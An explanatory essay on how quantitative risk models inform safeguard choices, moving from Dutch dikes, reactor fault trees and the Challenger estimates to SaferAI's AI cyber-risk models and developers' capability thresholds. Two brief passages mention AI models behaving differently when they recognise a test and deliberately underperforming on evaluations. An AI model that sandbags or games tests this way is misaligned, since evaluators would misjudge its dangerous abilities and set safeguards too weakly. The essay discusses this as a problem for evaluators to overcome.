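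In *Deep uncertainties in sea-level rise and storm surge projections* (2017), Oddo, Lee and colleagues reran the model with 137 years of tide records and with ranges instead of van Dantzig's single values. The storm-surge parameters affected the results most. They warn that a plan based on average values and a single measure of cost can be short-sighted, because it hides trade-offs such as that between construction costs and the chance of a flood.

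A small group of mathematicians spent a few months on the model. *Safe Dike Heights at Minimal Costs* (Zwaneveld and Verweij, 2014) traces the strictest Dutch legal standard, a yearly flood probability of 1 in 10,000 for the most populated part of the country, to this model. The old rule could not have produced that standard because it would have required about 10,000 years of records.

### The €7.8bn saving

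Van Dantzig's model handled economic growth incorrectly. Its solution returns a dike to the same flood probability after each round of work. Analysts were still using this solution half a century later, but Eijgenraam called it "both incomplete and wrong" in *Optimal safety standards for dike-ring areas*. In *From optimal to practical safety standards for dike-ring areas*, Eijgenraam explains that the expected yearly loss should stay within fixed limits as the economy grows. If the property behind a dike grows in value by 2% a year, it doubles in 35 years, so the flood probability must halve over the same period to keep the expected loss constant.

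In 2008, a second Delta Committee recommended making the legal standards at least ten times stricter, to allow for growth since 1953. The work would have cost an estimated €11.5bn. Kind (2014) notes that an earlier study had concluded that the standards along the Rhine and Meuse were already efficient on average, although that study called for more research to confirm this.

*Economically Efficient Standards to Protect the Netherlands Against Flooding* (Eijgenraam, Kind and colleagues, 2014) compared costs and benefits area by area and found that stricter standards were worthwhile in only three regions. It estimated that limiting them to those regions saved about €7.8bn compared with the committee's plan. The three regions account for two-thirds of the benefits of the proposed improvements. If they also account for the remaining €3.7bn of the plan's cost, each euro spent there brings about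 four times as much benefit as a euro spent elsewhere.

The €7.8bn saving is the team's own estimate, measured against a plan that the government had not yet adopted. But the model could have been wrong about most of the saving and still been a good investment. The Netherlands spends about €1bn a year on its flood defences, so the saving equals nearly eight years' spending, and even a €50m research programme would have cost less than 1% of it. The model needed little computing. Zwaneveld and Verweij report that the software behind the new standards took about 13 minutes on average to find a plan for a dike ring (a closed loop of defences around one area), and that their own version took 11 seconds. Most of the expense was in producing the inputs, which included extensive flood simulations.

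On these figures, two simpler rules would have done worse. Making every standard ten times stricter would have cost €7.8bn more, and keeping the existing standards would have forgone extra protection in the three regions where it was worth most.

Politicians adjusted the model's results before setting standards. In 2011, the responsible state secretary called an earlier version of the analysis "only a rough approximation of the actual situation" and asked for more local detail. The ministry accepted the recommendation in 2012, but in 2013 the minister announced that she would adjust the calculated probabilities because damage within a single dike ring can differ by a factor of 20 to 100, depending on where the dike breaks. Economic efficiency was one of three grounds for the standards that took effect in 2017, which also set a maximum chance of death for any individual and took social disruption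 into account.

### A failure the models left out

Van Dantzig's model and the software used for the 2014 study covered only floods in which water comes over the top of a dike. Dikes can also fail through piping, when water seeps underneath and washes out the soil. Zwaneveld and Verweij cite an estimate that failures other than overflow account for more than half of the flood probability in about half of all Dutch dike rings. The earlier analysts had assumed that engineers would fix such weaknesses first.

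Including piping in the model changes which safeguard is chosen and when. For dike ring 10, it doubles the estimated chance of a flood. Measures against piping would cost €78m there, while raising the dike by a typical 60 cm would cost €273m. In Zwaneveld and Verweij's model, the cheapest plan is to deal with piping alone in 2045 and raise the dike in 2095. A model limited to overflow could not have produced this plan, however accurately it described the sea.

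### Robust versions of the dike problem

The models above need a forecast of sea level. In *Adjustable robust strategies for flood protection*, Postek, den Hertog and colleagues (2016) looked for a plan that would meet the legal standards even if the sea rose 40% faster than forecast. They studied 150 dike segments near the mouth of the Rhine, along with large projects such as storm-surge barriers. The table compares three of their plans. Costs are present values and exclude €2.6bn for piping repairs that every plan needs.

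| Plan | Cost if the sea rises as forecast | Cost if it rises 40% faster |
|---|---|---|
| Plan for the forecast and repair later | €1,005m | €1,227m |
| Robust plan, fixed in advance | €1,201m | €1,201m |
| Robust plan with three dates for adjustment | €1,044m | €1,208m |

The fixed robust plan adds 20% to these costs, or 5% if the piping repairs are included. Most of that extra cost disappears if planners can adjust the plan after 20, 40 and 60 years.

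The costs in the table give little reason to prefer a robust plan. Planning for the forecast costs at most €26m more than the cheapest plan in either column, while the adjustable plan costs up to €39m more. The stronger argument for robustness is that later corrections would come too late for some segments. If the sea rose 40% faster and nobody corrected the forecast-based plan, 123 of the 150 segments would eventually fall below the legal standard, and some would still fall below it for a time even with corrections every ten years. The €1,227m cost also depends on engineers being able to raise the same dike more than once in 30 years. When Postek and colleagues kept their limit on how often a dike can be raised, no plan met the standards by 2110.

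The choice of method made little difference to what the planners would build first. The fixed robust plan included €607m of immediate dike work and the forecast-based plan €588m, with different heights on only 20 segments. The discount rate, which sets how much less a future euro counts than one today, mattered much more, and measuring the sea cannot show which rate is right. Lowering the rate from 5.5% to 2.5% changed the first step of the robust plan on 43 segments, by an average of 42 cm, and raised immediate dike spending to €940m.

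In *Using Direct Policy Search to Identify Robust Strategies*, Garner and Keller (2017) tested whether a simple rule for raising a dike could replace a long schedule. The rule sets a minimum gap between the water and the top of the dike, and an extra height to add whenever work begins. In their example, the water is at 30 cm, the dike is 40 cm high and the minimum gap is 15 cm. The planner adds 5 cm to restore the gap and another 10 cm as the extra height, which brings the dike to 55 cm. Both the minimum gap and the extra height depend on how fast the water has been rising and how much it has varied over the past 30 years.

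Garner and Keller compared this rule with a schedule that fixes the heightening for each of the next 300 years, using 100,000 possible futures. The adaptive rule gave better combinations of construction cost and flood damage and took less computing to find. A planner needs only water levels to follow the rule, but Garner and Keller needed a full model to choose its settings.

Dutch practice divides the work similarly. Analysts use a model to propose a legal standard for each dike ring, and inspectors check every six years whether the ring still meets it. Zwaneveld and Verweij report that the best standard for each ring correctly signalled when to strengthen it in 95% of the cases tested, across different assumptions about climate, economic growth and discount rates. Analysts calculate the best plan for one scenario and then check how it changes under others. Dutch authorities do not use formal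 robust optimisation because they consider it infeasible to assign weights to the climate and economic scenarios.

### How fault trees and event trees work

A dike has few ways to fail, but a nuclear reactor has thousands of parts that can fail in combination. The US Reactor Safety Study of 1975 (WASH-1400) was the first large-scale use of fault trees and event trees, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026). A **fault tree** starts from an unwanted event and works backwards to the combinations of failures that could cause it. An AND gate means several things must all fail, and an OR gate means any one failure is enough.

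Suppose that a reactor's emergency cooling has two pumps, either of which can do the job. Each pump fails to start one time in 100, and one time in 1,000 an operator mistakenly switches both off. If the pumps fail independently, the chance that cooling fails when needed is:

(0.01 × 0.01) + 0.001 = 0.11%

This design would satisfy a rule that every pump must have a spare, but the operator's mistake accounts for about nine-tenths of the risk. A third pump would reduce the risk by only 9%, while better controls that made the mistake ten times rarer would reduce it by 82%.

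An **event tree** works forwards from a first event through the success or failure of each safeguard. The table shows two branches for the same invented reactor. A large pipe break strains the cooling system more, so cooling is more likely to fail.

| First event | Yearly chance | Chance that cooling then fails | Yearly chance of core damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small leak | 1 in 100 | 0.11% | 1 in 91,000 |
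| Large pipe break | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The small leak causes core damage 11 times as often as the large break, although each small leak is less dangerous. Even if one of the two figures were wrong by a factor of five, the small leak would still cause core damage more often. The total is less reliable, because a shared manufacturing fault that disabled both pumps one time in 1,000 would nearly double the chance of cooling failure after a small leak.

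### The Reactor Safety Study and Three Mile Island

The Reactor Safety Study took three years and about $4m. A team led by Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer, analysed two American reactors and estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. American safety rules focused on the sudden rupture of the largest cooling pipe, because regulators assumed that a plant able to survive that could survive lesser accidents. The study found that small leaks, routine disturbances and human error contributed more to the risk than a rupture of that pipe.

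In 1978, a review committee chaired by the physicist Harold Lewis concluded that it could not tell whether the core-melt estimate was too high or too low, but it was certain that the study had understated the estimate's uncertainty. The committee still supported the method and wanted regulators to use it more. It complained that the study's findings about small leaks, disturbances and human error had too little influence on research and regulation.

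Six months later, at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, an interruption in the water supply to the steam generators led to a valve sticking open and a small loss of coolant. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the core melted. The accident combined all three neglected contributors. The study's estimate implied about a 1% chance of a core melt among the American reactors then running between the study's publication and the accident. The partial melt fits the committee's view that the study's uncertainty range was too narrow, though one event cannot show that the estimate was wrong.

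The study's ranking of accidents was therefore more useful than its headline probability. The cleanup at Three Mile Island cost about $1bn, so the $4m study would have paid for itself if acting on its findings had reduced the chance of that one accident by 0.4 percentage points. Regulators had the findings for more than three years before the accident but made little use of them.

A fixed rule helped to limit the harm. American regulators required a strong containment building around the reactor regardless of the estimated chance of a meltdown, and the building kept most of the radioactive material inside. This safeguard did not depend on a risk model predicting the operators' mistake.

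Regulators later used risk models to improve the fixed rules. Studies had identified the loss of all alternating-current power at a plant as an important route to core damage, and in 1988 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission required every plant to be able to withstand such a loss for a set period. The requirement is simple to state and inspect, but it came partly from probabilistic analysis. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, found that all five industries they examined, including nuclear power and aviation, used both fixed requirements and probabilistic models. They think risk modelling helped make these industries safer, though other changes happened at the same time.

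Fault trees, like the dike models, can miss failures that nobody thought to include. Jackson and colleagues note that the method suits systems with well-understood components, which makes it hard to apply to AI.

### The Space Shuttle estimates

When the Space Shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, NASA had no full risk model that both managers and engineers accepted. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the Rogers Commission that investigated the accident, wrote in an appendix to its report that estimates of the chance of losing a Shuttle on a flight ranged from roughly 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the lowest. He pointed out that at 1 in 100,000, NASA could launch a Shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

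The difference between the managers' and engineers' risk estimates was large enough to change almost any decision about safeguards. Suppose that losing a Shuttle cost $10bn, the same as a failure at the operator's facility, and that a safeguard would cut the risk by 80%. The safeguard would be worth $80,000 a flight on the managers' estimate and $80m on the engineers'.

Challenger was lost on the 25th shuttle flight, and the 24 successes before it were only slightly better evidence for the managers' figure than for the engineers'. If the risk was 1 in 100 per flight, as the engineers estimated, there was a 79% chance that all 24 would succeed. The accident was much stronger evidence, and it favoured the engineers. Someone who had given the engineers' figure a 1% chance of being right, and the managers' figure 99%, should have raised that 1% to about 89% afterwards.

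Counting past failures, which is much simpler than building a fault tree, would have exposed the problem earlier. Feynman cited a safety officer who had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was more reasonable for mature rockets, since the count included early mistakes, and that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100. The Shuttle used two solid-fuel rockets at every launch. Even if each had been ten times as reliable as a mature rocket, one or the other would have failed about once in 250 flights, which is 400 times the failure rate managers gave for the whole vehicle.

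The count could not show which part needed fixing. NASA kept a list of components whose failure could destroy the vehicle, and it included the rocket joint that failed on Challenger. But the list gave no probabilities, so managers could not use it to compare the joint with the many other entries. A fault tree with even rough probabilities might have helped them do that, if they had accepted the engineers' figures as inputs.

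NASA built detailed risk models of the Shuttle in later years, and near the end of the programme its analysts used one to estimate the risk of earlier flights. They put it at about 1 in 10 for the first flights and about 1 in 90 for the last ones. If that model is right, the engineers whom Feynman quoted were also too optimistic. However, with a 1 in 10 risk on every flight, the chance of 24 successes in a row would have been only 8%, so the flight record gives some reason to think the 1 in 10 estimate is too high.

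The analysts also found that the risk had barely fallen over the first 25 flights. It fell in steps, mainly after the losses of Challenger and, in 2003, Columbia showed engineers what to fix. The retrospective model drew on 30 years of flights, including both accidents. Analysts in 1981 would have had none of that experience, so they could have missed the same hazards and estimated a much lower risk.

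## What have quantitative risk models of frontier AI delivered so far?

Few people have tried to quantify the risk of catastrophes caused by frontier AI. Nobody has a record of such catastrophes comparable to the 30 years of Shuttle flights that NASA's analysts could check their model against. *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* notes that few published risk models explain how AI's cyber abilities might cause harm. It offers a model of worms that destroy data, as WannaCry and NotPetya did. SaferAI, an organisation that works on AI risk management, made a broader attempt in December 2025, when it published a general method and nine models of AI-assisted cyber attacks.

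### One ransomware scenario

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, treat the risk from a kind of attack as the product of four factors:

yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

Suppose that 100 criminal groups each attempt 20 attacks a year, 5% of attempts succeed, and each success costs the victim $300,000. The yearly damage is then $30m. If AI raised all four numbers by a quarter, the damage would rise to about $73m, because the increases multiply.

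The method has six steps:

1. Choose the scenarios. SaferAI's lists of attackers, targets and types of attack give 560 combinations, from which it picked nine. In the one followed here, a criminal group breaks into a small company through software exposed to the internet, steals and encrypts its files, and demands a ransom.
2. Divide the scenario into factors. The chance of success becomes a series of steps that an attacker must complete, much like a branch of a fault tree.
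3. Estimate each factor for attackers without AI, using past incidents and statistics from police, government agencies and security companies.
4. Choose a standard test of AI ability, or benchmark, as an indicator for each factor. SaferAI used Cybench, a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench, which contains 40 real software flaws.
5. Ask experts what each factor would be if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks up to a given difficulty.
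6. Combine the answers by Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with values drawn at random from the experts' ranges.

The estimates without AI are already uncertain. The table gives three that SaferAI used when it tested its review process on a ransomware attack of this kind.

| Step | Low | Best guess | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run malicious code on the company's computers | 20% | 50% | 90% |
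| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
| Collect files to steal | 75% | 90% | 95% |

The best guesses imply that an attacker completes all three steps 32% of the time. The low values give 4% and the high values 77%, a twentyfold range from only three of many steps. All three estimates are unlikely to be wrong in the same direction unless the errors share a cause, such as the poor public data on how small companies defend themselves. SaferAI warned that the source material for each of these figures was weak.

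To test the review, SaferAI falsified three of the 12 probabilities in a scenario and sent it to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is some evidence that reviewers catch large errors. But the test involved one person, and SaferAI had warned him that some values might be false.

The fifth step takes the most work. SaferAI approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. Each expert had to give 50 best guesses, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of difficulty, along with a range and a level of confidence for each guess. They then had to revise their guesses after a group discussion. According to *Quantitative AI Risk Assessment*, SaferAI's own summary, this one scenario cost $10,000 and took eight weeks. That cost is very small next to the $12m a year that perfect information would be worth to the operator in the running example. The shortage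 of suitable experts is a bigger obstacle than the money.

SaferAI then fits a curve to each answer. For probabilities it uses a beta distribution, which stays between 0% and 100%. For quantities such as damage it uses a related curve, the PERT distribution, whose average is:

average = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the damage from an attack is between $0.1m and $10m, and most likely $0.5m, the average is about $2m. Most of that comes from the upper limit, and doubling the limit to $20m would raise the average to $3.7m. The average therefore depends heavily on the upper limit, which is the value experts have the least evidence about.

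In each round, the simulation picks one expert, draws a value for every factor from that expert's curves and multiplies the values. The spread of the results shows how unsure the experts are about average yearly damage, but not how much damage varies between years or attacks. Murray and colleagues say the method therefore probably underestimates heavy-tailed risks, and they recommend modelling tail risks separately. So the method does not yet address the rare disasters for which choosing a safeguard is hardest.

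### Results of the nine cyber models

The main results are in Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. In seven of the nine scenarios, estimated damage was higher if attackers used the best AI of late 2025 than if they used none. It was higher still with a hypothetical model that could solve every task in both benchmarks. The increase from late-2025 AI was largest for phishing by amateurs. No single factor drove the increases across all the scenarios.

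The count of seven out of nine is weak evidence about cyber attacks in general, because SaferAI included only scenarios in which it expected AI to help noticeably. The two exceptions are also hard to interpret. In the models, AI reduced the damage from state espionage and from ransomware attacks on large companies. Part of the reduction came from a judgement that AI tools of the time would hinder skilled attackers. The rest came from the estimates' ranges, which were often narrower with AI than without it. In the example above, suppose that AI doubled the most likely damage to $1m, but the estimator also lowered the upper limit from $10m to $2m. The average would still fall from $2m to $1m.

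Human experts estimated only the small-company scenario. Their uncertainty grew with the assumed ability of the AI, and their distribution of total damage was so lopsided that more than three-quarters of it lay below the average. SaferAI's summary charts the median damage for this scenario, but a planner choosing a safeguard needs the average, as in Howard's argument about nuclear plants.

The models seem more useful for finding **bottlenecks**, the steps at which attackers fail most often. SaferAI measures each step's contribution with the logarithm of its success rate:

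share of the obstacle = ln(success rate of the step) / sum of ln(success rate) over all steps

For the three best guesses in the table, running malicious code makes up 60% of the obstacle, gaining administrator rights 31% and collecting files 9%. An AI tool that made running the code certain to succeed would double the attacker's overall success rate, while one that did the same for collecting files would raise it by only 11%. In the scenario that humans estimated, gaining administrator rights was a bigger bottleneck than moving between computers for attackers without AI, but a smaller one for attackers with the AI of late 2025. A company that trusted the ranking could use it to decide which defence to strengthen first.

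An AI developer would learn less about its own safeguards from these models. They assume that attackers have full access to the AI's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not improve. They can therefore set an upper limit on a filter's value but cannot estimate how well a real filter would work. If AI raised annual damage in one scenario from $30m to $73m, even a perfect filter could save only $43m a year. Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions at this stage, and SaferAI has not yet checked the models against real incidents.

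### Language models as stand-ins for experts

Getting estimates from human experts took eight weeks per scenario, so SaferAI could not do it for every scenario. For the other eight scenarios, it asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to estimate the effect of AI while playing five different cybersecurity experts. One human expert then checked the answers for implausible values.

SaferAI also ran this procedure on the small-company scenario to compare it with the human panel. The AI's probability estimates were within 6% of the humans' on average and never more than 15% away. Its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Three of the four factors are quantities, so errors of that size can compound, and if all three were 70% too low, the total would be too low by a factor of 37. In the actual comparison, the humans' estimate of the increase in total risk was sometimes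 more than ten times the AI's.

The human panel is not a reliable standard either. One expert's estimate for AI-assisted attackers was a third of the figure for attackers without AI, and another expert gave the same answer for every level of difficulty. But the experts were more uncertain about questions further removed from existing AI, while the language model's uncertainty showed no clear pattern. The estimates for the eight scenarios assigned to the language model may therefore understate both the total risk and the uncertainty about it.

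Agreement between human and AI estimates would not prove that either was right. In their report on a workshop of 22 experts, Jackson and colleagues add that the method is circular, because the AI models supplying the estimates are of the same kind as those being assessed. They also expect policymakers to trust AI estimates less than human experts' estimates, even where the AI performs as well.

### Networks and bands

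SaferAI's models are simple **Bayesian networks**, diagrams in which arrows connect causes to effects and each effect has a probability for every combination of its causes. SaferAI uses them to follow an attack step by step and estimate the damage. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) uses Bayesian networks to judge whether a threat has crossed a limit that should trigger action, such as a pause in deployment. Its networks model the wider system, which can include the defences as well as the attack, and its case study is phishing.

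In an invented example, a regulator wants to know the chance that phishing losses will exceed a limit this year. It thinks there is a 30% chance that attackers have a capable AI model and a 50% chance that email providers have upgraded their filters, and it treats the two as independent.

| | Filters upgraded | Filters not upgraded |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers have a capable AI model | 10% | 40% |
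| Attackers do not have one | 1% | 5% |

The overall chance of exceeding the limit is 9.6%. It rises to 25% if tests show that attackers have a capable model, then falls to 10% if the regulator ensures the filters are upgraded. A regulator with a trigger of 20% would know when to act and which action would be enough.

The table is hard to fill in because each added yes-or-no cause doubles the number of entries, from four with two causes to 1,024 with ten. A standard network also cannot contain loops, so it cannot directly represent attackers and defenders who keep adapting to each other.

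Wisakanto and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, ask for much less precision. As Murray and colleagues describe the approach, assessors place each harm in a band for severity and a band for likelihood, and the bands span orders of magnitude. A ten-level scale then combines the two. To choose a likelihood band, they multiply three probabilities:

P(harm) = P(capability exists) × P(misuse, if it exists) × P(harm, if misused)

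Whether a band is precise enough depends on the price of the safeguard. Suppose the operator's engineers can only place p between 0.1% and 1%. The operator should buy the safeguard if it costs $1m a year, because it breaks even at 0.0125%, but not if it costs $100m, because it then breaks even at 1.25%. A finer estimate might change the decision only if the break-even point falls within the band, as it does at the original price of $20m, where it is 0.25%.

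### Two studies of biological risk

In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity, along with 22 superforecasters, about the yearly chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. The median expert put it at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted safeguards such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and making AI models harder to misuse.

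If the survey's estimates are right, they could justify a large programme of safeguards. Cutting the annual chance of at least 100,000 deaths by 1.1 percentage points would save an average of at least 1,100 lives a year. If a regulator valued each life at $5m, the safeguards would be worth at least $5.5bn a year. Even if the experts had overstated the benefit tenfold, safeguards that cost less than $550m a year would be worth more than they cost.

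Nobody can check the 1.5% or the 0.4%. The same experts mostly expected AI to reach the virologists' level after 2030, but test results suggested that it already had by 2025. Their epidemic estimates could still be right, but they depend partly on how well the experts understand what AI can do.

A trial by Hong and colleagues, published in February 2026, measured only whether AI helps novices carry out laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of making a virus. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either AI models and the internet or the internet alone. Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the whole sequence, compared with five of the 76 in the other group (6.6%). When the researchers pooled the individual tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

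The trial was too small to rule out a dangerous effect on the full sequence. Researchers would need about 630 participants, four times as many as took part, to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6% at the usual 5% significance level.

Even so, the result could change some decisions. Suppose a hypothetical filter costs $20m a year and removes all the help that AI gives to novices. If attacks by novices would cause an expected loss of $5m a year without AI, the filter pays for itself only if AI multiplies the risk by more than five. Someone who had feared a tenfold effect, and who took the trial's interval as a guide to the overall risk, would now decline the filter. If the expected loss without AI were $100m a year, the filter would pay for itself at any multiple above 1.2. An operator that minimises expected cost would then buy it based on the estimate of 1.4, even though the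 interval includes multiples below 1.2. An operator that waited for statistical proof of harm would not buy it.

The step from the trial to a yearly risk is the weakest part of that calculation. If AI multiplied success by 1.4 on each of three successive tasks, the combined effect would be 2.7, or 0.41 and 18 at the ends of the interval. An analyst would also need to know how many people would try to make a weapon and how often a finished virus would cause an epidemic. Luca Righetti has tried to make this step by estimating how much the chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise if AI enabled a given additional share of science students to make a virus as complex as influenza. The trial also tested AI models from mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about how much newer ones would help.

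### Weak evidence and hidden connections

The workshop's participants thought poor evidence limited every approach to modelling AI risk. Benchmarks can show that an ability exists but not how often someone will use it to cause harm. AI models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, and developers may not report unfavourable results. The participants wanted benchmarks built for particular risk scenarios. SaferAI's experience supports this. In the small-company scenario, estimated damage was much more sensitive to results from BountyBench, which uses real software flaws, than to results from Cybench, which uses puzzles.

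Incident records have different gaps. The usual databases of software vulnerabilities do not record whether AI helped anyone find or exploit them, and estimates of the damage from attacks vary widely between sources. As AI becomes a normal tool for attackers, attacks without it will also become harder to observe, so analysts will lose the baseline for measuring its effect.

Most current risk models also assume that their parameters are independent. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations and ten parameters have 45, which is too many for experts to estimate well. But the assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI model that is good at writing malware is probably also good at hiding it.

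The error can be large. Suppose an attack has five steps, and the analyst thinks that AI-assisted attackers complete each step either 40% or 80% of the time, with equal probability. If the steps are independent, the average chance of completing all five is 0.6⁵, or 7.8%. If the same underlying ability determines all five, the average is:

(0.4⁵ + 0.8⁵) / 2 = 16.9%

Assuming independence would then understate the risk by more than half, for the same reason that squaring the average understated the chance of two failures at the operator's facilities. SaferAI reduces this problem by estimating each step for a stated level of AI ability and drawing all the values in a round from one expert. It does not model the link between an attack's chance of success and the number of people who attempt it, although profitable attacks should attract more criminals.

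The workshop discussed building several imperfect models and comparing them, as weather forecasters do. Two models' estimates of yearly damage might differ tenfold even though both show one safeguard preventing more of it than another. That would help someone choose between the two safeguards, but deciding whether to buy either would still require a rough estimate of the damage.

### Asking insurers to price written scenarios

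All these models can omit a disaster that nobody has imagined. To address this, *Dark Speculation*, a paper from November 2025, proposes that one group write detailed accounts of possible catastrophes, insurance underwriters assign each one a probability and a cost, and decision-makers combine the results. It recommends keeping the writers independent of the underwriters. Carpenter made a similar proposal in August 2026.

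Underwriters have experience pricing events with little history, and a written scenario gives them something specific to assess. They would still have no record of AI catastrophes to work from. If they only supplied estimates and sold no insurance, they would also lose no money by being wrong.

Real insurance prices would give them a reason to be careful, but a premium covers the insurer's costs and profit as well as the expected loss. If an insurer agreed with the operator that p averages 0.208% and added 30% for costs and profit, it would charge about $27m a year to cover a $10bn loss. An operator that divided this premium by the loss would conclude that p was 0.27%, above its break-even point of 0.25%, and would buy the safeguard by mistake. The price of a policy with a payout limit would also give no information about losses beyond that limit.

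### The charge of false precision

Supporters of risk models argue that even bad numbers are easier to correct than vague words. If a model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and it does not, reviewers know the model is wrong somewhere, whereas a prediction of "significant" harm is hard to refute. Numbers in a common unit also let planners compare AI with better-known dangers. Even before they produce numbers, analysts benefit from mapping the path from an AI ability to a harm, because they have to state assumptions they would otherwise leave unstated.

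The workshop's participants worried that more detail could give "a false sense of accuracy", because a model with many poorly known parts can give very different results when one of them changes. In an online discussion of SaferAI's summary, a critic proposed asking experts directly for the total damage instead. Experts who estimate the total can allow for things the models leave out, such as companies improving their defences as losses grow. The critic argued that if experts agree on every narrow question but disagree about the total, they must disagree about the structure of the model, and that the organisers have hidden this disagreement by choosing the structure themselves.

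SaferAI's defender replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that people who answer a broad question may each have a different scenario in mind. He cited a textbook that refers to three studies, from 1988 to 1996, in which breaking a question into parts produced better estimates. A direct estimate would also not show which step of an attack to defend. But he conceded that SaferAI had not compared the two approaches, and that combining the answers might undo the accuracy gained by asking narrower questions. SaferAI hopes to collect both kinds of estimate and use the direct one to check the detailed model.

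How much the imprecision matters depends on which way the model is likely to be wrong. Workshop participants thought that many current models give a lower bound on risk, because they cover only some of the ways harm could occur. If such a model put the operator's p at 0.3% or more, the operator could buy its $20m safeguard without modelling the remaining paths. If the lower bound were 0.2%, the operator could not safely decline the safeguard, because the remaining paths might raise p above 0.25%.

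## How are safeguards for frontier AI chosen today?

The largest AI developers already have rules for adding safeguards, and most of these rules avoid estimating the probability of harm. They rely on **capability thresholds**, which are levels of ability at which a developer has committed to stronger safeguards. The developer tests a model for a list of dangerous abilities and adds the safeguards attached to any it has. The developer doesn't have to estimate how many people would misuse the model or how often they would succeed. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, compared developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* and found that they also set conditions for halting development or deployment if the safeguards are too weak.

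### Thresholds in place of probabilities

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) rates a model High if it would significantly increase an existing risk of severe harm, and Critical if it could cause severe harm in an unprecedented way.

| Area | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Enables experts to develop highly dangerous new threats, or makes a biological threat without human help |
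| Cybersecurity | Automates attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or finds and exploits useful software flaws | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or plans and carries out new kinds of attack |
| AI research | Helps every OpenAI researcher as much as a strong mid-career engineer would | Fully automates AI research |
| Response | Strong security and, in the first two areas, safeguards against misuse before release | Halt development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |

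None of these entries is a probability. OpenAI makes a rough judgement about risk earlier, when it decides which abilities to track. The ability must plausibly lead to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must also be able to measure the ability, so a danger without a good test is left off the main list, however serious it is.

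Anthropic has used a similar scale of AI Safety Levels (ASLs), and Google DeepMind sets critical capability levels. Thresholds like these leave out many of the factors that determined yearly damage in the earlier ransomware model, such as the number of attackers.

### Acting as if the danger were real

Tests often fail to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. In 2025, companies including Anthropic added safeguards without settling whether a new model could help novices make biological or similar weapons. Anthropic had ruled this out for its earlier models but could not for Claude Opus 4, released that May, so it adopted its ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution. These included filters against requests for help with such weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model.

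OpenAI followed the same rule two months later. It rated its ChatGPT agent High in biology while saying it had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe harm. Coulton (2025) reports in *OpenAI* that by December 2025 the company was assuming new models could pose a High risk. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explicitly states that the company has treated models as crossing a threshold when it was "unable to rule out" that they had, even without direct evidence.

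The rule was most burdensome for GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out a Critical level of cyber ability. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. After more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that the model was the first to meet the threshold. By then OpenAI had spent several weeks strengthening its protections, much like an operator that rents a safeguard while a study runs. Its response in August was milder than its framework prescribes for a confirmed Critical model, because work that met the new security standards could continue.

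"Treat as dangerous if danger cannot be ruled out" is a robust decision rule. If the evidence leaves both possibilities open, the developer acts on the worse one. An operator following this rule would buy its safeguard unless it could rule out the account in which p is 1%. Whether this also minimises expected cost depends on the safeguard's price.

| Yearly price of the safeguard | Chance of the 1% account above which buying minimises expected cost |
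|---|---|
| $1m | 0.25% |
| $5m | 5.3% |
| $20m | 24.2% |
| $50m | 62.1% |

At $1m, the precautionary rule and the expected-cost rule almost always agree, because even a 0.25% chance that the worse account is correct justifies buying. They disagree at the original $20m price and 20% chance, and at $50m they disagree over a much wider range of beliefs.

The result also depends on how much evidence it takes to rule out a possibility, which OpenAI leaves to "holistic judgment". In the earlier example, an all-clear from the engineers reduced the chance that the 1% account was right from 20% to about 3%. An operator that dismisses possibilities below 5% could then rule that account out. An operator that dismisses only possibilities below 1% would buy the safeguard whatever the study found, so it would gain nothing from the study. If a second study also gave an all-clear, and its errors were independent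 of the first's, the chance would fall to about 0.4%, so the two studies together could be useful to that operator.

OpenAI also leans towards caution by treating the ability it finds in any one test as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools may bring out more. A model might also deliberately do badly on a test, in which case the *Preparedness Framework* calls for either a way of testing that overcomes the problem or a conservative upper bound on the model's ability.

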